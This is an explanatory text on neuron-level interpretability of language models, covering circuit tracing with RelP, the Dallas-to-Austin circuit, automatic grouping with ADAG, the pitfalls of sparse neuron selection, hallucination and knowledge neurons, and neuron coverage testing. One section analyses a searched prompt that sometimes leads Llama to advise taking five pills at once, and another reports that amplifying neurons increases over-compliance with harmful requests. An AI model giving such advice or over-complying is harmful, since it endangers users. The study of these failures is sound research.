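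Circuits made from activations before the MLP's final projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the MLP's outputs, even though each MLP in the model has far more neurons than output coordinates. The likely reason is that the projection mixes the neurons together. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the outputs, which made neurons look far worse than they would have if the comparisons had used the activations.

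When integrated gradients was the scoring method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Changing the scoring method removed the remaining difference in size.

### How RelP assigns credit

The new scoring method was RelP, short for relevance patching. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) based it on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes credit backwards through the network from the output. At each layer, the technique divides the credit from above among the units below in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons.

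The score of a neuron is

(h − h′) × slope of m in a simplified network

where h is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and h′ is its activation on the paired one. The simplified network gives the same output as the real one on this input, but it treats several nonlinear steps as multiplication by a constant:

- In normalisation, the number that divides the residual stream stays fixed.
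- In attention, the weights that decide how much each token takes from the others stay fixed.
- Swish(z) becomes z times a fixed number, the value that 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) has on this input.
- Where a gated neuron multiplies its two factors, each gets half of the slope.

The gated neuron from the first section illustrates the last two rules. Its weighted sums were 2 for the gate and 1.5 for the other, and its activation was 2.64. Multiplying each sum by its ordinary slope gives credits of 3.27 for the gate and 2.64 for the other sum, which total 5.91, more than twice the activation. RelP treats Swish(2) as 2 × 0.88 with the 0.88 fixed, which lowers the gate's credit to 2.64. It then halves both credits to 1.32, so they add up to the activation.

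RelP needs one backward pass, where integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment. But it holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses neurons that matter only because they change those weights. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness on the original model, though, so a circuit that left out too many such neurons would have scored badly.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of SAE features were no sparser, and experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

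The comparison favoured SAEs in one respect, because Arora and colleagues let the circuit include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit when its score was high enough. That unit can carry a lot of information that nobody has interpreted. On the other hand, they tested a particular family of SAEs on Llama, and others might do better. A circuit of 200 neurons could also be harder to describe than one of 200 features.

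For most behaviours, researchers can't write a second sentence that differs in just one respect. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with zero in place of the activation from the second sentence, and MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs did. This makes the method usable for more behaviours. The experiment is a weaker test of how the method handles messy text, because the sentences still came from the same four templates.

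### Connections between the neurons

A list of neurons doesn't show how they work together, so Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between them. A connection's score is the share of the receiving neuron's activation that came from the sending neuron, multiplied by the receiving neuron's score. If the receiving neuron has an activation of 4 and a score of 2, and the sending neuron supplied 1 of the 4, the connection's score is 1/4 × 2 = 0.5.

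They counted only direct connections, leaving out influence that passes through other MLPs. This worked better than counting every route. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, they reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 connections. This circuit is small compared with the whole model, but too large to follow by eye.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

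Subject-verb agreement takes a single decision, so to find intermediate steps, Arora and colleagues used a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already studied this question in other models, using learned features. A model could go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between the question and the answer.

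They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of this kind. For each one, they added up the five highest logits for the next token and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that total, apart from 12 they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: Dallas (2 neurons), Texas (2), state (6), capital (6), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). The groups matched the categories in the Anthropic study, though the model and units were different.

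The researchers then steered the model by multiplying the activations of a whole group by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named state capitals, but for other states. This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the switch to another state's capital.

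The exception was the "state" group, which didn't change the top answer. Other neurons may do the same job, or the model may not need the word "state" to answer this question. The scoring method may also have overrated these neurons, since a neuron that raises all five top logits equally gets a high score but doesn't affect which of them comes first.

Some of these interventions were strong. The researchers chose one multiplier for each group, and a multiplier of −4 reverses an activation's sign and quadruples its size. That can push the model into a state that no text would produce, the problem Grant and colleagues described.

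In a gentler experiment, Arora and colleagues changed a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, in layer 23 of 32, multiplying its activation by numbers from 0 to 2 across the 50 questions. In a majority of cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had apparently identified the state but failed to go on to its capital.

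Huang and colleagues found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could change the model's answer to the one for another prompt, even on a task about capitals. One neuron can be enough to interrupt a step even if redirecting it takes many.

### Recalling facts through many neurons

The Dallas circuit depends on the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Shone and Dunlap studied more generally how models recall facts, in answer to the objection that facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

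Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are spread across many neurons, since they usually had to switch off many of them before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several interpretable paths. This resembles the Dallas circuit, in which the groups of neurons for the city, the state and the capital each contribute something recognisable.

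If they are right, looking for "the neuron that stores the capital of Texas" is a mistake, but a researcher can still explain the answer by naming the neurons that led to it. Removing one fact from a model could then damage others too, because a neuron for Texas presumably helps with many facts about Texas.

How strongly the finding suggests that neurons are readable depends on how loosely "related" is defined. On a question about Dallas, many active neurons will have something to do with cities, Texas or geography, whether or not they contribute to the answer. A useful comparison would be the share of related neurons among active neurons that made no difference when switched off.

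### Why hand-built circuits are hard to trust

The Dallas circuit is persuasive partly because it is small, but people made it small by choosing 23 of 257 neurons. They chose the ones with meaningful descriptions, which made the result easy to read. Steering shows that most of the groups can influence the answer. To show that the 23 neurons are enough, the researchers would have to replace the other 234 and check whether the model still said "Austin".

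*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why selection of this kind is risky. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. According to the paper, many interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

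They recommend testing an explanation against explicit alternatives. For the Dallas circuit, one alternative is that any 23 of the high-scoring neurons would look about as convincing if someone who knew what to expect sorted them into groups. The steering results are evidence against this, since they matched the groups' supposed roles, but a direct comparison would be stronger evidence.

The descriptions are another weak point. One of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description that is mainly about Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as responding to words ending in "un". Both neurons may well help to produce "Austin", but someone with only the descriptions would struggle to explain why.

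Keeping all 257 neurons would avoid the problem of selection, but Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. This is probably worse in larger models, since inneratom-ai found that they need more neurons on each token.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

The same team tried to remove the manual steps in a follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its pipeline finds a circuit with RelP, groups the circuit's neurons and describes each group in words.

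ADAG represents a neuron by two lists of numbers. The first records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second records how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the top logits. Most earlier descriptions relied on the text around the token where a neuron fires, which is too narrow. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect the output from a distance. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

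To decide whether two neurons belong together, ADAG compares their input lists and their output lists separately, giving each comparison a similarity between −1 and 1. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If they respond to the same tokens but push the answer in opposite directions, the harmonic mean is 0. This matters because steering a group of neurons that cancel each other would seem to have no effect.

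The approach mostly works. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means. But the groups overlap considerably, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly groups are separated. The researchers also choose the number of groups by hand, so someone else could reasonably divide the same circuit differently.

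ADAG generates its descriptions with an adapted version of the explain-and-simulate procedure of Bills and colleagues. On eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions did about as well as an expert's for inputs (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because the pipeline kept the best of 20 attempts for each group and a language model did the scoring.

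ADAG then analysed the capital questions from start to finish. On the Dallas question, the model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting most of the 64 groups to zero had little effect on the top answers, but a few stood out:

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
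| "not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

The first two results agree with the hand-built circuit. Without the first group, the model gets as far as the state but not its capital. Without the second, it identifies the state with less confidence and gives some probability to the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighbouring state. These results support the two-step account more strongly than the original 23 neurons did, because nobody picked neurons by hand to fit it.

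### When a group's label points the wrong way

The second case had no known answer. An automatic search had found a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, the user complains of having received "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and says they are in a hurry. The model may tell them to take all five at once. Small changes in wording varied the rate of harmful replies from 0 to 88.5%.

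Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for each of about 150 versions and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They measured how each group's contribution correlated with the rate of harmful replies across the versions. Then, on the original prompt, they set each group to zero or doubled it and had a language model judge 50 replies. With the groups unchanged, 28% of the replies were harmful.

| Group | Correlation with harm | Harmful replies at zero | Harmful replies when doubled |
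|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as expected from their correlations. One, triggered by the word "pills", appears to suppress harmful replies, and the other, triggered by "ridiculous", appears to promote them. The effects are large, although setting the first group to zero also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%.

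The labels of the other three are misleading. Setting "medication safety deflection" to zero eliminated harmful replies, although its protective label and negative correlation with harm suggested that they would become more common. "Urgent medication reminders" shows the same reversal, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this group has more to do with following instructions in general. Setting "unsafe pill advice framing" to zero doubled the rate of harmful replies, although its label suggested that the rate would fall.

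Part of the mismatch may arise because ADAG traced contributions to the first token of the reply, while the judge assessed the whole reply. A group can make a reply more likely to open with a particular word without making the advice that follows safer. The mismatch may also arise because the correlations compare different wordings of the prompt, while the steering results come from one wording.

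## Checking whether the right neurons were picked

The circuits in the previous section contained hundreds of neurons. Some researchers claim that only a handful of neurons is responsible for a behaviour, and have named skill, safety, knowledge and hallucination neurons. If they are right, each of these behaviours has a location in the network. Their evidence is usually that the chosen neurons predict the behaviour and that changing them has some effect. Both can be true even if a different handful would predict and affect the behaviour just as well.

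### How a sparse classifier picks neurons

The usual method trains one classifier on all the neurons at once, whereas the one-neuron probes described earlier test them singly. For each response, the researcher records every neuron's activation h and whether the behaviour occurred. The classifier gives each neuron a weight w and predicts the probability of the behaviour:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

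Training looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The second term is the L1 penalty. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the researcher reports the neurons whose weights survive.

Some penalty is necessary, because Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 MLP neurons and a researcher may have only 2,000 labelled responses. Without one, the classifier could fit the labels perfectly by chance. But the penalty also guarantees a short list, and a larger λ makes it shorter, so a short list is not evidence that few neurons are involved. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) points out that in linear regression, the L1 method (the lasso) can't keep more predictors than there are examples.

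The choice of neurons can also be arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, and the classifier predicts best with a total weight of 2 on that number. It can split the weight in any way without changing its predictions:

| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

When two neurons have identical activations, the L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split between them, so nothing in the data determines which neuron the researcher reports. The L2 penalty, a common alternative, is smallest when the weight is split equally.

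Real neurons are rarely identical, but when two are nearly identical, a trivial difference decides which one the L1 classifier keeps. If the second neuron's activations are 1% larger in the training sample, a weight of 1.98 on it has the same effect as a weight of 2 on the first, so the L1 classifier puts all the weight on the second. With an L2 penalty, the weights would be 0.99 and 1.00. In another sample the first neuron's activations might be slightly larger, and the L1 classifier would keep that neuron instead. Zou and Hastie say that the lasso tends to keep one of a highly correlated group and "does not care which one is selected".

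Accuracy on new data doesn't reveal the problem, since either neuron predicts equally well. High accuracy can also come from a good classifier working with badly chosen neurons, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They ranked the coordinates of a model's word representations by relevance to each of several grammatical attributes, such as number and tense, then gave the top-ranked ones to a classifier. In some cases, one type of classifier did better with a random or deliberately reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking.

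### Hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or unsupported as fact. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six models for neurons that predict hallucination. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, without ever declining.

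For the tokens that contained the answer, they measured each neuron's contribution as

length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the MLP's whole output

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5, and the MLP's output has a length of 20, the neuron's contribution is 2 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.05. Lengths have no sign, so a gated neuron gets the same contribution whether it adds or subtracts its output vector. An L1 classifier trained on these contributions gives some neurons positive weights. These neurons, which contribute more when the model hallucinates, are the H-Neurons.

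The selected neurons made up at most 0.35 of every 1,000 neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, that was about 35 neurons. A classifier using them identified hallucinations on TriviaQA with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the accuracies were 71.0% and 56.0%.

H-Neurons did not always beat random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neurons scored 43.1%, while random neurons scored 50.6%. On the same questions in Mistral-7B, H-Neurons scored 91.1% and random neurons 80.9%, which means much of the signal in that case was available almost anywhere in the network.

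Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by numbers from 0 to 3. Larger multipliers generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The researchers concluded that H-Neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. The trend wasn't steady in every model, and they suggest that strong amplification may push a model out of its normal range. They also accept that simple scaling isn't enough to control hallucination in practice.

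Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons suppressed. This protects the model's abilities, but it also means that the selection already accounted for the effect of suppression, which matters when judging these interventions.

### Five checks on Gemma 3 4B

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search and added five checks on the neurons it found. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, with questions from TriviaQA, the biomedical dataset BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of general questions from the web. They kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including those that predict correct answers, so their sets of neurons aren't strictly comparable with the original H-Neurons.

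Detection worked again. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random hallucinated response a higher score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for Gemma 3 4B, with the first three checks, were:

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on held-out responses | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| Neurons with a correlated partner | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
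| Overlap between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share also ranked top with an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

(The TriviaQA checks come from a repeat run that selected ten neurons, where the first run had selected nine.)

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. When neurons are correlated like this, which one an L1 penalty keeps is arbitrary. But two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variation, so some of the left-out neurons would be imperfect substitutes.

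**Stability under resampling.** Cavus and colleagues drew five new training sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and selected neurons from each. They measured the overlap between two selections by IoU, counting neurons instead of pixels. If each selection has ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that about six are the same. That is far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons, so the classifier is detecting a real pattern, but the selection is too unstable to support a claim about exactly these ten neurons.

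**Sparse and dense rankings.** An L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons. If ten nearly identical neurons share a total weight of 2, each gets about 0.2 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.5. An L1 penalty could instead put the whole weight of 2 on one of the ten, which would then rank first. We would therefore expect the low agreement in the table if the selected neurons came from large correlated groups.

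**Random-neuron controls.** Suppressing the nine TriviaQA neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482. Out of 500 questions, that is about 12 fewer correct answers for the selected neurons and 7 fewer for the random ones. Cavus and colleagues report that the drop for the selected neurons is statistically significant and that random neurons don't reproduce it, but the random neurons produced more than half of it. The significance test compared suppression with no suppression, so it doesn't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

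The drop in accuracy is also odd, because suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should make the model more accurate. The model might have declined to answer more often, which the grading counted as wrong, or some of the suppressed neurons might predict correct answers. Suppression might also have damaged the model more generally. Cavus and colleagues did not test for this, and they call such a test the most important follow-up.

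**Overlap across datasets and models.** The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open selections shared one. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three. Three of Gemma's TriviaQA neurons also appeared among MedGemma's BioASQ neurons. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also in Gemma's BioASQ selection, which makes it a good candidate for testing individually.

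Cavus and colleagues say their results refine the original claim rather than refute it. They present their cut-offs, such as 0.7 for correlation and for overlap, as rules of thumb. Both of their models belong to one family, so the checks still need to be repeated on the other families that Gao and colleagues studied.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models on six subjects and found less support for the original claim. Their classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but 0.563 on other subjects. Completely suppressing the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They describe the neurons as "diagnostic markers" rather than "causal levers".

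The poor transfer between subjects may partly reflect what Vaddi and Vaddi counted as a hallucination. They counted any wrong answer, on tasks that included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code. Mistakes on such different tasks may have little in common. Cavus and colleagues used three datasets of factual questions, and their classifiers transferred better, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The lack of a causal effect is also compatible with the original experiments, because Vaddi and Vaddi measured wrong answers whereas Gao and colleagues measured over-compliance.

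### How prediction and causation can both hold without a unique location

Suppose 50 neurons all become more active when a model is about to guess, and each adds 0.1 to the score for giving an answer instead of declining, for a total of 5. Any one of them predicts guessing well, so a classifier with an L1 penalty might give weight to just one. Suppressing that neuron lowers the score by 0.1, which changes only the closest decisions. The neuron does predict guessing and help to cause it, but so do the 49 that the classifier left out.

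The Gemma results look similar. A classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the neurons selected separately for the two datasets did not overlap. Cavus and colleagues think the selected neurons are a small sample from a larger correlated structure. Suppressing a whole correlated group would test this directly. If they are right, it should have a much larger effect than suppressing only the few neurons the classifier picked.

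A stable selection doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) searched BERT's residual stream for coordinates that distinguish AI-generated text from human writing, and repeated the search for text from six language models. Their selections were more stable than those for Gemma, with average overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76, and the 45 to 62 most stable coordinates were enough to reach 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy.

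They then replaced the selected coordinates with their averages and tested a classifier that used all 9,216. For five of the six language models, its accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points. The other coordinates carried enough of the same information to make up for the loss. Blicharz and Grunwald therefore call their selection "one sufficient subspace among others". (They changed only the classifier's input, so the experiment tests what BERT encodes, not what it uses.)

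### Knowledge neurons and their critics

Researchers dispute whether single facts have a location in a network. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___." They used integrated gradients, rather than a trained classifier, to score how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability of the correct answer. They repeated this with several wordings of the same fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, which should exclude neurons that respond to only one phrasing.

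"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports about four neurons per fact. But its method adjusts the threshold until the average lies between two and five, so the small number is largely built in. The results of changing the neurons' activations are more informative. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone lowered it by only 1.47%. Pairs of facts about different kinds of relation shared almost no knowledge neurons, which suggests that the neurons were fairly specific.

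Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the output vectors of these neurons. The model gave the intended new answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. The search found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", and by the same measures grammar was about as localised as facts. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which isn't plural and only tends to appear before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and that calling this knowledge is a mistake.

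They also found that suppressing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. This is compatible with the large effects on probability that Dai and colleagues reported for facts. For example, a 29% fall lowers a probability of 60% to about 43%, and if the next best answer has 20%, the model still gives the same answer.

Two other studies question whether the facts are stored in these neurons. According to *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), separate sets of neurons can store the same fact, and the model needs only one set to be active. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that the attribution method picked many of the same neurons for unrelated facts. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. On this account, the neurons steer the model towards common function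 words, and the facts come through attention. However, the test used only 20 prompts and one layer.

Dai and colleagues called their work preliminary and their edits a proof of concept, and said that interactions between knowledge neurons remained largely unexplored. They still hypothesised that MLPs store facts, and the criticism of that hypothesis is stronger than the criticism of their measurements. Niu and colleagues confirmed that a few neurons can shift the probabilities of related words, but deny that this amounts to storing a fact.

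Some recent evidence favours localisation. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other entity across different prompts. The researchers then activated such a neuron at a placeholder word that named no entity. For many entities, this gave the model access to facts about the entity that the neuron responds to. Activating another entity's neuron was less effective. This is a better control than activating a random neuron because it tests whether the effect is specific to the entity. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models.

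### What each pattern of results permits

A researcher can match the wording of a claim to the checks that the neurons have passed:

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The neurons predict the behaviour on new data | "These neurons carry information about the behaviour." |
| They also have close substitutes, or change between resamples | "This is one of several sets that predict the behaviour." |
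| The selection is stable, but removing it changes little | "This set reliably carries the information, but the behaviour doesn't depend on it." |
| Removing them has an effect, but random neurons have a similar one | "We found no effect specific to these neurons." |
| Removing them has a clearly larger effect than removing random neurons | "These neurons contribute to the behaviour by this amount." |
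| Removing them abolishes the behaviour, removing their correlated partners doesn't, and other abilities survive | "In this model, on these inputs, the behaviour depends on these neurons." |

Only the last row comes close to locating a behaviour in the network, and the researcher would still have to repeat the test on other datasets before dropping the qualifier "on these inputs". For Gemma 3 4B, the evidence supports saying that a few neurons predict wrong answers to factual questions and that other sets of neurons probably would too. It is still unclear whether suppressing the selected neurons has more effect than suppressing random ones.

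## Using activations to test or monitor a network

An activation can reliably indicate a network's output even if it doesn't explain that output. In the exclusive-or network, the neuron h3 has no effect on the output but matches it on every input, so someone could tell the network's answer from h3 alone.

Before releasing a network, engineers can check how many of its neurons a set of tests activates. Once the network is in use, they can monitor chosen neurons for signs of harmful text or unwanted behaviour.

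### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often measure what share of a program's statements their tests run, because a bug can't show up in a statement that never runs. DeepXplore brought this idea to neural networks in 2017, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). The measure is

neuron coverage = neurons above a threshold on at least one test input / all neurons

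Suppose a layer has four neurons and the test set has three inputs:

| Test input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the tests cover A, B and C, so coverage is 75%. With a threshold of 0.5 it is 50%, and with 0.75 it is 25%.

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, describe several finer variants. Most of them compare the tests with the range of activations that each neuron had on the training data. If that range was 0 to 1 for all four neurons, the results are:

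| Variant | What the tests have to reach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| K-multisection, with 4 sections | Each quarter of each neuron's range | 7 of 16 |
| Boundary | Values above and below each neuron's range | 1 of 8 |
| Strong activation | Values above each neuron's range | 1 of 4 |
| Top-k, with k = 1 | Each neuron being the most active in its layer | 2 of 4 |

Another variant, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), comes from NASA's methods for testing ordinary software. Tests cover a connection between layers if they include two inputs between which one neuron changes, the rest of its layer doesn't, and a neuron in the next layer also changes. Checking this takes a lot of computation. In one version, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of neurons, reaching about 210 billion for each pair of inputs in Llama-3.1-8B. The 2026 evaluation on language models did not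 include that version.

Usman and colleagues measured how much of several networks was covered by the standard test sets. Among them, two LeNet networks recognise handwritten digits, ResNet20 classifies small photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates a plane's position relative to the runway's centre line.

| Coverage (%) | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100 | 96.12 | 100 | 67.65 |
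| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 30.95 | 74.03 | 99.16 | 61.76 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.81 | 67.05 | 13.99 | 52.94 |
| K-multisection, 10 sections | 95.0 | 90.7 | 98.75 | 62.35 |
| K-multisection, 1,000 sections | 60.23 | 59.10 | 71.16 | 43.54 |
| Boundary | 0.87 | 0.58 | 5.55 | 2.01 |

ResNet20 has the highest coverage of the four networks at a threshold of 0.5 but the lowest at 0.75, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold. Boundary coverage is low throughout because the test data closely resemble the training data.

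High coverage is also easy to get without testing much. Without the added neuron h3, the exclusive-or network has only two neurons, h1 and h2. The input (1, 1) activates both, so that one test gives full coverage. If a fault set both outgoing weights to zero, the network would still correctly output 0 on that test, but it would get (0, 1) and (1, 0) wrong. Coverage measures only whether neurons fire, which their outgoing weights don't affect.

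Usman and colleagues acknowledge that almost every input to a network exercises almost every neuron, whereas a test of an ordinary program runs only some of its statements. The network's behaviour varies with the activations' values. Their tool therefore also reports how many tests met each condition. This shows when a covered neuron has barely been tested, for example because it fired on only one test out of 10,000.

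### Whether coverage goes with robustness

People who use coverage hope that a well-covered network will also be robust, meaning that small changes to an input designed to fool it don't alter its answers. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this on 100 image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

They trained 25 networks, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on CIFAR-10 photographs. They used three attack methods to produce images that mislead each network, then retrained it three times, each time adding the images from one method to the training data. This gave 100 networks, for which they computed eight kinds of coverage and two measures of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an image that changes the network's answer, and the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change with the input.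 A higher CLEVER score and a lower Lipschitz constant indicate a more robust network.

To compare coverage with robustness, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of networks. Ignoring ties, it is

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score, a measure of robustness, with τ between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant relationship with the Lipschitz constant. On the photographs, k-multisection coverage and top-k coverage also correlated negatively with the CLEVER score. Only strong activation coverage correlated positively with it, and the correlation was weak.

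Dong and colleagues used the same test set for every network trained on the same kind of image, so the differences in coverage came from the networks and don't show that better tests make a network worse. A network whose neurons activate easily will get high coverage from almost any test set, whether or not it is robust. The practical claim for coverage is that a test set with higher coverage will reveal more of a single network's faults, and comparing different networks provides little evidence for or against that claim.

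In a retraining experiment, Dong and colleagues measured how much the misleading images raised the coverage of the test set, and compared this with how much retraining on such images changed the network's robustness. Across all the kinds of coverage they tested, the only significant relationship was a negative one between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on the photographs. So images that add more coverage don't seem to be better for retraining.

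But this comparison could have missed a modest relationship because it used only 42 retrained networks for digits and 33 for photographs, three from each original network. The images also came from attacks rather than from a tool that searches for inputs that raise coverage.

Dong and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Coverage may be so easy to achieve that it doesn't separate robust networks from fragile ones. Retraining also adjusts the whole network, unlike a bug fix, and can produce one that behaves quite differently. On the photographs, robustness improved more when retraining preserved more of what the original network could do, with a moderate correlation (0.4 to 0.7).

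Many of the coverage measures correlated with each other, so a test set's good scores on several of them shouldn't be counted as independent checks. Some results also depended on the type of network. The GoogLeNet family often showed the opposite pattern to the others, especially when Dong and colleagues compared properties of the attacks with gains in robustness.

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes a similar negative result for agents that learn from rewards. In an earlier study of two agents playing Mountain Car, a simple driving game, high neuron coverage did not correspond to high rewards. Like Dong and colleagues' first comparison, this result concerns how good the network is, so it provides little evidence about how well a test set finds faults.

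### The case for measuring coverage anyway

Defenders of coverage testing argue by analogy with ordinary software. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) says that software tests are more likely to find a problem when they run more of the program's statements. Likewise, a network's tests should exercise as many different neuron activities as possible, and accuracy alone can't show whether the tests do this.

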